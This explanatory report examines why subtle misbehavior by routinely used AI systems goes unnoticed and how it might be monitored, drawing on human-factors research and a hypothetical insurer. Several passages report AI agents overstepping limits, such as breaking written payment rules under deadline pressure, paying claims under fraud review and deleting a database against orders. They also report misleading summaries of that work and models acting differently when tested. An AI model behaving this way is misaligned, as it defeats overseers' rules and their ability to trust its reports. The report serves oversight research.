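# Detecting subtle misbehavior in AI systems that have become part of routine work

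## What changes when an AI system becomes routine

Organizations now use AI systems for everyday work such as sorting insurance claims, answering customers or changing software. People check the results closely at first and less closely later, often for the sensible reason that the results have been fine. Small errors, or a slow change in how the system behaves, can then continue for weeks before anyone responsible finds out. Psychologists, software engineers and regulators have studied why this happens and what kinds of monitoring prevent it.

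A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a week for burst pipes, dented cars and stolen bicycles. A language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) reads each claim and sends it to immediate payment, to an adjuster (an employee who investigates claims and decides how much they are worth) or to the fraud team.

### From trial to habit

During the spring trial, adjusters also sort every claim themselves, without seeing the model's choice, and the claims manager reviews the disagreements each afternoon. There are few, and in some of them the model is right. By summer the adjusters no longer sort claims in parallel. They watch the model's choices on a screen and occasionally stop one. By winter, without anyone having decided to stop checking, the manager gets a one-page summary on Mondays and new staff rarely think about the model.

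*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes the same decline in oversight. A person starts "in the loop", approving each action, moves "on the loop", watching a stream of actions, and ends "out of the loop", reading a summary afterwards. The paper gives two causes. People stop genuinely checking a system that is usually right, and once a machine acts in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck that the organization removes. The paper argues for this account without measuring it, but what happened at the insurer that year fits it well enough.

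Most real insurers are at an earlier stage. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, covered 347 European insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, but most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. In the United States, 88% of 193 auto insurers told the NAIC, the state regulators' association, in 2022 that they used, planned to use or planned to explore AI, so that figure includes insurers that were not yet using it.

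The invented insurer's AI system is in *routine use*, meaning staff rely on it daily without deciding each time whether they should. The claims manager is the system's *overseer*, the person with the duty and power to check, stop or correct it. The insurer also runs a *monitor*, software (often itself an AI model) that reads a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags some of them. This monitor flags unusually large payments and then passes them to the manager for a decision, which is called *escalation*.

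### Misbehavior that looks normal

*Subtle misbehavior* is output or action that looks normal but departs from what the organization wants. It can be a simple error. Suppose the model swaps the day and month on some repair bills, so that 4 May becomes 5 April. A customer whose car was hit on 20 April is then referred to the fraud team, because the repair seems to predate the accident. The model's note on the file is fluent and, given the wrong date, logical.

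Sometimes an AI system reads everything correctly but lacks a fact it needs. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files. One of them, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and personnel staff may see, but nothing visible to the assistant showed this. Wu and Gong gave five models 60 such risky cases each, and every model carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of them. Because they deliberately hid the decisive facts, the results don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office, but they do show that a helpful system can break a rule by carrying out a well-meaning request.

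*Value drift* is a gradual change in the priorities a deployed system shows in its choices, such as how it weighs caution against speed. It is harder to spot, because each decision can be defensible on its own. The insurer wanted doubtful claims to go to an adjuster, but over the year the model comes to favor speed and pays borderline claims without review that it would have sent to an adjuster in spring.

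In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether models drift from their assigned goals. They told models to maximize a hedge fund's profits, then sent them messages pressing for low-emission stocks instead. All but the oldest model held to the profit goal over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which the oldest had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. The team also had models order a queue of emergency-room patients, and measured drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible number. A score of zero means the queue is in the instructed order, and one means that order is completely reversed.

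The instructions in that second simulation put insured patients first, while the pressure pushed toward treating the sickest first. Many readers would call drift in that direction an improvement. It is still value drift, because the term means a departure from what the organization asked for, whether or not the organization asked for the right thing.

The last form is quietly disregarding a limit. The insurer's handbook forbids paying any claim under fraud review until the fraud team releases it. By now the system can also issue payments, and when someone asks it to clear the backlog by Friday, it clears all of it, including the claims under review.

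Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office tasks with this structure for *Unfinished-Bench*. The rules in these tasks protect things such as a claim on hold for fraud review. The researchers gave the tasks to 12 openly available models working as *agents*, meaning they could operate software tools and carry out a task over many steps. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. This rose to 43.6% when the software also pressed them to keep going until the task was complete.

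Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under that pressure, the agent had seen the rule before it first used a work tool, and in 87 of 98 such runs the team examined closely, the agent had written the rule down. One task concerned a research grant payment that needed two signatures and had only one. The agent noted that an exception was meant for re-sending payments the bank had returned. It used the exception anyway and reported, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation," which a busy manager would read without questioning.

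These percentages measure what agents do when a goal and a rule conflict, but not how often the two conflict at work. Lee and colleagues designed every such task so that the agent could not finish without breaking the rule and had nobody to ask. Rates under pressure also varied by model, from 1.0% to 89.7%.

None of this misbehavior requires intent. The misread date and the shared folder plainly involve none, and "priorities" in the definition of value drift refers only to a pattern in the choices. The agent that writes down a rule and then breaks it is harder to classify, and some people will want to call that deliberate. In the runs that Lee and colleagues examined, agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. An overseer can leave the question open, because somebody has to notice that the money has left the account whether or not the agent intended to break the rule.

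### Visible and silent failures

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to change nothing. The breach was serious, but the founder could see that the data was gone, so they could complain and start repairs.

A *silent failure* is one during which no alarm, test or complaint alerts a responsible person. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes several from a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. In one, a logging fault saved an error page where the assistant kept its news signals. The language model mistook the error text for news and wrote an industry analysis about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The analysis went out as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

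A failure that is silent in this sense can still leave traces. Another component of Wu's system could not find a file, so it ran without its filter for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the entry. The insurer's misread dates would lead customers in the fraud queue to complain about the delay, but the call center would file their complaints under slow service, and the claims manager would never connect them with the model.

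Passing tests also do not rule out such failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of AI agents on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which tests passed despite a security fault. The tasks came from collections that focus on security, so the proportion would not apply to claims handling.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a system competent enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous than one whose failures stay obvious. Their paper is a perspective piece and offers no count of harms to support the comparison, but part of the reasoning holds without one. When faults are obvious, staff repair them or management withdraws the system, so the faults that remain after a year of service will disproportionately be ones that look like ordinary work.

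### Complacency and bias

Two human habits help such faults survive, and people often confuse them.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has performed well for a while. One of the insurer's motor adjusters is assigned to reread forty of the model's payment decisions a day, on top of a full caseload. The adjuster rereads all forty in April, fifteen a day in August and none in the week before Christmas.

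*Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a home insurance adjuster opens a claim file with photographs that show old rust around a leak the customer says began last night. The adjuster pays the claim anyway because the AI system recommends it.

The two cases need different remedies. The motor adjuster needs to open more files. The household adjuster already has the file open, so opening more would only lead to more payments made because the model recommended them. A rule that household adjusters record their own view before the recommendation appears might help.

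In practice the habits overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments to that date and concluded that attention plays a central role in both. They found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as happens with the motor adjuster. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

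Those experiments predate today's AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The report lists helping users form accurate expectations as one possible remedy, which is slightly at odds with the older finding about training.

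Neither habit shows up in the insurer's paperwork. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally assigned but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They point out that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the system may be very good or the reviewers may not really be checking. The approval rate can't distinguish between these, so the insurer needs to know the *prevalence* of faults (the share of all cases that are faulty) and the reviewers' *catch rate* (the share of the faulty cases they look at that they recognize as faulty). It could estimate the catch rate by placing known faults, called *seeded errors*, among the real claims to see whether anyone finds them, but it has never tried this.

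### Why testing before release is not enough

The insurer tested its model before the trial, and the model did well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, addresses why measurement should continue after deployment. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system is "put into at least partial working operation in production or application". It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider effects on the economy or society.

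Post-deployment monitoring is a broad category. Even the insurer's spring trial counts as post-deployment if the model was sorting live claims. Monitoring includes a clerk who rereads twenty files on a Friday as well as the software this section has called a monitor.

Rao and colleagues, who drew on a literature review and three workshops, consider testing before release valuable but give several reasons why it is not enough on its own. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens with real users and workflows. The same model can also respond differently to the same input, so a correct answer in testing does not guarantee a correct one in use. Researchers have also found some models detecting that they were being tested, and those models may behave differently in use.

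The cases a system receives can also change, which is called *input drift*. For example, a hailstorm or a new type of policy alters the mix of insurance claims. Input drift may make the output worse, but tests from last spring cannot show whether it has.

Better tests would help up to a point, but even a small difference between test and workplace can matter, as the results of Lee and colleagues show. They ran each task in a second version that differed only in that the user stated the rule in the request. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in 1.5% of runs when the user stated it and in 66.0% when it was in an internal document, in both cases without any added pressure to finish. An insurer that tested this model with the rule in the request would have released it with great confidence, even if the rule was in the handbook when the model was put to work. A better test would have caught the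 problem only if the testers had guessed beforehand that the rule's location mattered. Measuring the model's behavior in use doesn't require that guess, although someone still has to read the results.

### Two questions

The claims manager therefore needs to know why misbehavior goes unnoticed once a system is routine, and which monitoring methods bring it to the attention of someone who can act.

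Researchers have studied these questions in many ways. Some spend months in workplaces watching how people treat the systems they depend on. Psychologists run experiments on people who supervise machines or check an AI system's answers. Engineers write up failures, and others give a deployed model the same tasks month after month to see whether its behavior changes. Surveys and workshops record the checks that organizations report doing. Statisticians work out how many cases a reviewer must read to have a fair chance of finding a rare fault. A few companies have published records of automated monitors in use, and a few trials have compared ways of keeping human reviewers alert.

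## Fieldwork on infrastructure, breakdown and AI tools at work

Ethnographers study people by spending long periods among them, watching what they do as well as asking them about it. Anthropologists made the method famous, and since the 1970s researchers have also used it in laboratories, hospitals and offices. It is useful for studying unnoticed AI misbehavior because an observer in the room can see, for example, whether an insurance adjuster opens the file.

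The sociologist Susan Leigh Star helped to found a Society of People Interested in Boring Things, whose members' topics included how to measure urine output on a Dutch surgical ward. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, Star (2002) admits that it is terribly difficult to see any social order by watching people press keys. But studying dull things can reveal the decisions built into them. The International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes used in death certificates and insurance software, has a code for falling from a commode but none for falling from an elephant. Somebody once decided which accidents to include, and the clerk who picks a code today has no reason to think about that decision.

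### The worm biologists

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) is a study of the Worm Community System, software meant to link about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny transparent worm. The system put the worm's genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter in one place. Over three years in the early 1990s, Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. The two researchers belonged to the project team but did not write the software, and they passed what they learned to the designers.

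Most of the biologists liked the system, but most never signed on. They first had to buy a suitable computer, install a windowing program and download the software over the network. A step that seemed simple to a designer raised a string of questions for a biologist about what the words meant. In one laboratory, the program was installed on a machine that belonged to plant researchers upstairs, and the worm group could use it only on evenings and weekends. The richest laboratory had a large new grant and had installed its own cables, but was still waiting for its workstations. One of the poorest used the system actively on outdated machines because its head enjoyed tinkering. Meanwhile, simpler internet tools became available, and many biologists turned to those.

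Star and Ruhleder also found that people's reports of who uses a system can be wrong. One of them spent almost a week in a large city looking for a site to observe, following up laboratories on the list of users. Everyone knew of someone else who used the system, but nobody used it themselves. Star and Ruhleder did not think people were being dishonest. The biologists expected to be connected any day and discounted the obstacles. In 2002, Star was blunter and mentioned lying, as well as users who showed evaluators one system and then went back to another for their routine work. Either way, a survey would have counted people who did not use the system. An insurer that asks its adjusters whether they check the model's decisions takes the same risk, because sincere people may describe the checking they mean to do.

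Star and Ruhleder suggested replacing the newsletter's fixed issues with continual updates, which would have been easy. Some biologists wanted this, but others said that deadlines made people write and that the arrival of an issue made people read. In one laboratory, the members divided each issue among themselves. One senior researcher thought that even six issues a year would turn the newsletter into "background noise". These are a few people's opinions about a newsletter, but they should worry any organization that replaces periodic reviews of its AI system with a live dashboard, because nobody has a particular reason to open an always-available dashboard on any given day.

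Star and Ruhleder proposed eight properties of infrastructure:

- **Embeddedness:** it sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies.
- **Transparency:** people do not have to reinvent or assemble it for each task.
- **Reach or scope:** it extends beyond a single event or place.
- **Learned as part of membership:** newcomers have to learn about it, while members of the group take it for granted.
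- **Links with conventions of practice:** it shapes a community's habits and they shape it, as when computer keyboards inherited the typists' QWERTY layout.
- **Embodiment of standards:** it plugs into other infrastructure in standard ways.
- **Built on an installed base:** it inherits the strengths and limits of what was there before, as optical fibers follow old railroad lines.
- **Becomes visible upon breakdown:** people notice it when the server is down, the bridge washes out or the power fails.

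According to *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020), the ninth property of infrastructure in Star's 1999 article *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* is that it is fixed in modular increments. This means that nobody installs or changes all of it at once.

By winter the invented insurer's claims model has most of these properties. New adjusters learn that the model sorts the claims while they are learning other office basics, such as where the stationery is kept. The model also has an installed base, since it reads bills from repair shops that use different date formats.

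Later writers mostly repeat the eighth property, visibility upon breakdown, and the worm study gives it rather little support. The Worm Community System never became infrastructure for most of its intended users, and Star and Ruhleder doubted that it ever would in its original form. The biologists were struggling with a system they had never taken for granted. Star and Ruhleder present the property as a general observation at the start of the paper, with three examples of failures that are impossible to miss.

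### Invisible to whom?

Star and Ruhleder thought that infrastructure is invisible only to some people, so they preferred to ask *when* something is an infrastructure, meaning for whom and during what activity. A cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, while a plumber works on the same pipes. Star wrote that "one person's infrastructure is another's brick wall." Star's 1999 article gives the example of a staircase, which most people climb without a thought but which stops a wheelchair user. The 2002 paper adds the highway engineer, who researches the tarmac that others drive on, and the blind computer user, who has to work around the web's graphics.

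In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, a review of anthropologists' work, Larkin (2013) calls the claim that infrastructure stays invisible until it breaks "a partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure as a whole, "flatly untenable". The review includes examples of infrastructure that was visible to people. People in one Mumbai slum knew their two water pipes by diameter and by the political party that had supplied each. Residents of Soweto could take apart, rebuild and hack their water meters. President Suharto of Indonesia launched a satellite by pressing a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger.

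The slogan deserves this criticism, but it is a little unfair to Star, who by 2002 had called the definition of infrastructure as an invisible background "both too shallow and too absolute". For anyone responsible for an AI system, the Mumbai pipes are a more useful example than the dagger. Water there was scarce and came only at certain times, so residents had to work to get it and learned a great deal about the system in doing so.

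People who repair things may learn as much. In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson (2014) asks whether fixers can see things that designers and users miss, and argues the point from philosophy and examples, without measurements. William James and John Dewey held that conscious thought begins where habit fails, and repairers spend much of their working day at that point. Jackson also observes that maintenance leaves few of the documents and statistics that production does. According to *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure*, Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift treat breakdown as the default state of infrastructure, which people keep going by constant repair.

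If that is right, the first person to learn that the insurer's model has gone wrong may be a clerk who keeps correcting dates before payments go out, or a customer whose honest claim was sent to the fraud team. Neither has any part in the Monday summary. Both also have limited knowledge. The customer, for example, sees one delayed claim and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern or just bad luck.

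Some faults also have no victim who would complain. When the model gradually comes to favor speed and pays weak claims without review, the customers who get the money are happy. The insurer will therefore hear much more about wrongful delays than about wrongful payments, and a manager who relied on complaints would conclude that the model errs only on the side of caution.

The clerk may have a reason not to report the corrections, even when asked. Star's 1999 article discusses nurses, much of whose work goes unrecorded. According to *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure*, Star saw a dilemma in making such work visible, because unnoticed work "fades into the wallpaper" but visible work becomes a target for the hospital's cost accountants. A clerk who reports spending an hour a day correcting the model's dates may be thanked, or may have that hour cut from next year's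 budget.

### A factory that printed its old lists

*The organization is a repair shop* follows a 2013 change of business software at a German company of about 115 employees that makes aluminum cans for products such as deodorant. Staff said the old software held too much data and had begun to overwrite old records. The managers replaced it while it was still running because they feared it could stop working reliably at any minute.

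On the day of the change, four people in the planning office noticed that the new system was behaving oddly. They checked its output against lists they had printed from the old system and found mistakes such as wrong item numbers. Another fault was obvious without checking, because the shipping department did not know which labels to use and finished cans piled up until the next day.

The missing labels stopped the work, so everyone heard about them. A wrong item number is harder to notice because it looks like any other. The planners could check theirs because they were expecting trouble and, for a short time, had a second, independent answer to compare with. The insurer was in the same position during its spring trial, when adjusters still sorted every claim themselves. By summer it had understandably given up the second answer, because producing it meant doing all the work twice.

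The factory's new software still needed constant repair two years after it was introduced. An early problem was that shift supervisors had to register finished goods at a computer. Their machines often failed, and they dealt with those first, but the shipping department could not send out unregistered goods. The planning staff already walked over several times a day with new orders, so they began to carry back a paper list of finished goods and type it in themselves. Someone looking only at the software would have seen that the goods were registered, but not that the planning staff had to collect the lists by hand.

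### Bankers, nurses and radiologists

The factory's software mainly kept records, which staff could compare with the goods on the floor. A tool that analyzes or judges is harder to check, because its users may not know how it reached a result.

Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, uses the term *black boxing* for trusting tools at work without understanding how the tools work. Anthony spent two years studying four groups in an investment bank and found that they validated financial analyses in two distinct ways. Since all four groups had the same employer, the bank's general rules can hardly explain the difference, and a manager who wanted to know how a team validates its work would have to observe that team.

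This matters partly because complex tools embed assumptions that workers would previously have made themselves, as Anthony (2018) points out in the dissertation *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*. Suppose the value of a company depends on how fast its sales will grow. An analyst who chose the growth figure can defend or reconsider it. If the software supplies the figure, the analyst may not realize that there was a choice to make.

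In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke University's hospitals. This AI system estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is hard to diagnose early. The study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023). Its main finding is that the system disrupted existing social arrangements, which people had to repair before the technology could work as intended. Sendak, who worked on the project at Duke, describes successful uses of machine learning in routine care as exceedingly rare, so the case is probably not typical.

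Much of the repair fell to the rapid response nurses, who relayed the system's warnings to doctors. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. When doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro struggled to explain. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said. The nurses developed new ways of working that made the warnings more acceptable. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. The hospital kept the system, largely thanks to the nurses.

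This success can both help and hinder the detection of subtle misbehavior. Nurses who pass on warnings every day are well placed to notice if the warnings change in character. But a suspicious doctor who demands reasons, though irritating, is also a check on the system, and the better the nurses become at smoothing things over, the less often anyone will ask for reasons.

Radiologists sometimes disregard AI tools altogether. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a field study of three departments in a major US hospital, where AI tools gave opinions on breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgment and gave no reasons. Radiologists in only one department consistently took the tool's result into account, by working out how it related to their own knowledge. In the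 other two departments, radiologists did not try to do this, and the result did not enter into their final decisions.

Ignoring a tool is the opposite of automation bias. It keeps the tool's mistakes from reaching patients, but if radiologists never examine the tool's answers, it could get steadily worse without anyone in the department knowing.

### Breakdowns that interrupt nothing

Noticing a power cut takes no expertise, because the lights go out for everybody at once. An outage at the company that hosts the insurer's model would be just as obvious. But when the model misreads a date, it answers as quickly and in as good English as ever, and the adjuster keeps working.

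Jackson draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why interruption matters. People stop consciously thinking about a tool when it works as they expect, and they notice it again when the material world resists or obstructs what they are doing. A fluent wrong answer doesn't obstruct their work, so it doesn't draw their attention back to the tool. For example, the personal assistant that Wu built turned an error page into industry news and delivered its digest as usual.

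The eighth property therefore fails for the kind of breakdown that matters most here. Older infrastructure has silent faults too. Lead in drinking water has no taste and doesn't affect the flow, so the water company has to test samples to find it. Complaints would alert the company only to faults that customers notice, such as burst mains and brown water. Similarly, an overseer can't tell from a language model's record of uninterrupted service whether its outputs have been good.

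The model is harder to test than the water, though. A laboratory can measure lead by a standard method and compare the result with a fixed limit. But a competent person has to read a claim to judge whether it deserved immediate payment, and two good adjusters may disagree.

Some wrong answers do get stopped by a check outside the AI system. A bank will reject a payment to an account that does not exist, but it will process a payment that is £400 too high. An organization can add more such checks by keeping an independent record to compare with, as the can factory did for a while, and some designers deliberately leave a system's seams visible so that users notice them. Even an ordinary outage could let the insurer repeat the spring trial on a small scale. If the model went down for a day and the adjusters sorted that day's claims by hand, the insurer could run the model on the same claims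 afterwards and compare the results.

### What an observer in the room can miss

Fieldwork is good at finding out how things happen when records don't show it. No database had a record of the sheet of paper that the factory's planners carried back to their office, and the biologists were listed as users while they were still waiting to be connected. People who design monitoring schemes need to know about informal checks like the planners', because they are easy to destroy by accident. Moving the planners to another building would have ended their check, and the plan for the move would not have included that effect.

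This fieldwork doesn't show how often things happen. Anthony studied one bank, and Elish and Watkins studied one hospital system. The worm biologists were a close-knit community and, by their own account, an extremely friendly one. We know that some doctors at Duke distrusted the warnings, but not what proportion did, and even a careful count there would not apply to another hospital.

The technology has also changed. Sepsis Watch produced a warning that a nurse had to take to a doctor, whereas a current AI agent may read a claim, write the letter and issue the payment. That leaves fewer people who might notice a fault and fewer conversations for an ethnographer to observe.

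A more basic difficulty is that observers mostly learn of a fault when somebody in the room notices it, so they can miss silent failures. Suppose an adjuster reads a file carefully, accepts the wrong repair date, 5 April, and agrees that the claim looks fraudulent. An ethnographer at the next desk would correctly record that the adjuster checked the file, but would have to know the real date to see that the check failed. Psychologists avoid this problem in the laboratory by planting the fault themselves.

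## Laboratory experiments on people who watch automation

An experimenter who plants a fault knows exactly when it began and can see whether anyone caught it. Experimenters can also change only the machine's record of success and see how closely people watch it as a result, which fieldworkers can't do. People in the classic experiments watched gauges or searched pictures of luggage, so the faults they had to catch were simpler than a misread repair date. But the idea of automation complacency comes largely from this work.

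### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, computers ran much of the work in process plants and cockpits, and people monitored the computers. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people are badly suited to that job. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

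Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when something unusual is wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The insurer will face this problem when adjusters who joined after the spring trial, and never sorted claims by hand, have to judge the model's choices.

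Citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

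Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's view. This problem applies less to the insurer, whose adjusters can judge a claim well in twenty minutes, but the insurer bought the model to avoid spending that long on each claim.

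Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. The insurer's model gives no obvious sign of failure when it misreads a date.

This is all argument, supported by other people's studies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to examine how well the argument had held up, and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

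### Four gauges and a joystick

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in detail a similar experiment with 24 adults in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

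Each person had three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and were responsible for four temperature and pressure gauges, which the computer monitored for them. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the computer usually turned on a red warning light and corrected the problem within four seconds. Sometimes it failed silently, leaving the green "OK" light on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key.

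Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, leaving two for the person to catch. For a second group, it caught nine (56.25%) in every block, leaving seven. For a third, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to stay alert when the computer's reliability alternated between high and low. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that each similar encounter reinforces that view. By this reasoning, a computer that was consistently good or consistently bad would encourage a fixed view.

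Detection rates did not differ significantly between people with a steady computer and those with a changeable one in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the steady group stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, leaving people to handle every malfunction themselves. The steady group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

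The researchers were somewhat surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference within the steady group. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. With 24 participants in four subgroups, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, it gives no support to the idea that reviewers will stay alert if an AI system is mediocre, since they may get used to its errors.

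Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers artificially raised its failure rate, so it would be rash to make a good system erratic.

Even two missed malfunctions every ten minutes would be a lot in most workplaces. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a rarer event, a single automation failure per session. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

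### Why the other tasks matter

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also ran the gauge task on its own, without the joystick or the fuel. People then detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was steady or changeable. The gauges were no more interesting than before, so boredom alone cannot explain the misses in the three-task version. (Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned displays on which very little happens, and these gauges misbehaved every minute or so.)

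*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, centers on attention. A joystick target drifts as soon as a person neglects it, while automated gauges mostly need no intervention, so it is sensible to give the joystick more attention. Each period without a noticed failure then seems to confirm that choice, because a person who isn't looking at the gauges doesn't see the failures that would correct it. The experimenters had also encouraged this by telling people to focus on the two manual tasks. They had warned people that the automation was imperfect and that they must catch what it missed, but the warning evidently didn't make them watch the gauges closely enough.

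The same account explains why experts become complacent too. Expertise helps a person interpret a gauge only once they look at it, and experts have usually seen more trouble-free service than novices. Practice alone adds to that experience, but changing the work itself might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that handing an automated task back to people for a while could improve their monitoring.

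Attention also connects complacency to automation bias. The review divides the errors that bias produces into omissions, where a person does nothing because the aid gave no warning, and commissions, where a person follows wrong advice. Someone who misses a drifting pointer under a green light has made an omission error, which an outsider could describe as either complacency or bias. Since instructions don't prevent bias, a memo telling the insurer's motor adjuster to stay vigilant would probably help less than a smaller caseload.

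### Missing rare things without a machine

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search artificial images of luggage for targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. It adds that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

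This effect differs from the effect of long, dull watches that Bainbridge described. In the older vigilance experiments, the signal appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. A claim file also stays in view, and the reviewer misses the target despite having as much time as they want.

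Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they need before they report a target). If *H* is the share of targets a person reports, *F* is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

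- sensitivity: *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*
- criterion: *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

A reviewer who reports 90% of faulty files and 10% of sound ones has a sensitivity of about 2.56 and a criterion of zero. If the criterion rises to 0.8 while sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer reports only 68% of faulty files and 2% of sound ones. The reviewer now misses about three times as many faulty files, despite being just as able to tell them from sound ones.

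Real searchers show a similar pattern. Caruso and colleagues mention miss rates rising from 10% to 30–40% when only prevalence changed. In their combined data, the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) toward answering "nothing there", while sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

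The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. This matters for the insurer, whose reviewers rarely get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which people missed more of the rare hazards only if they received feedback. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start putting doubtful cases in the rare category. An adjuster who rarely sees a real error might therefore start flagging trivial ones. The laboratory miss rates give the insurer good reason to measure its reviewers' catch rate, but they are a poor basis for estimating it.

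Overall prevalence can also mislead, because some faults are much rarer than others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had seen the rarest items less often and so knew them less well, which may account for part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a reviewer at the insurer who reliably catches missing signatures could be very bad at catching swapped dates, and a single overall catch rate would hide that.

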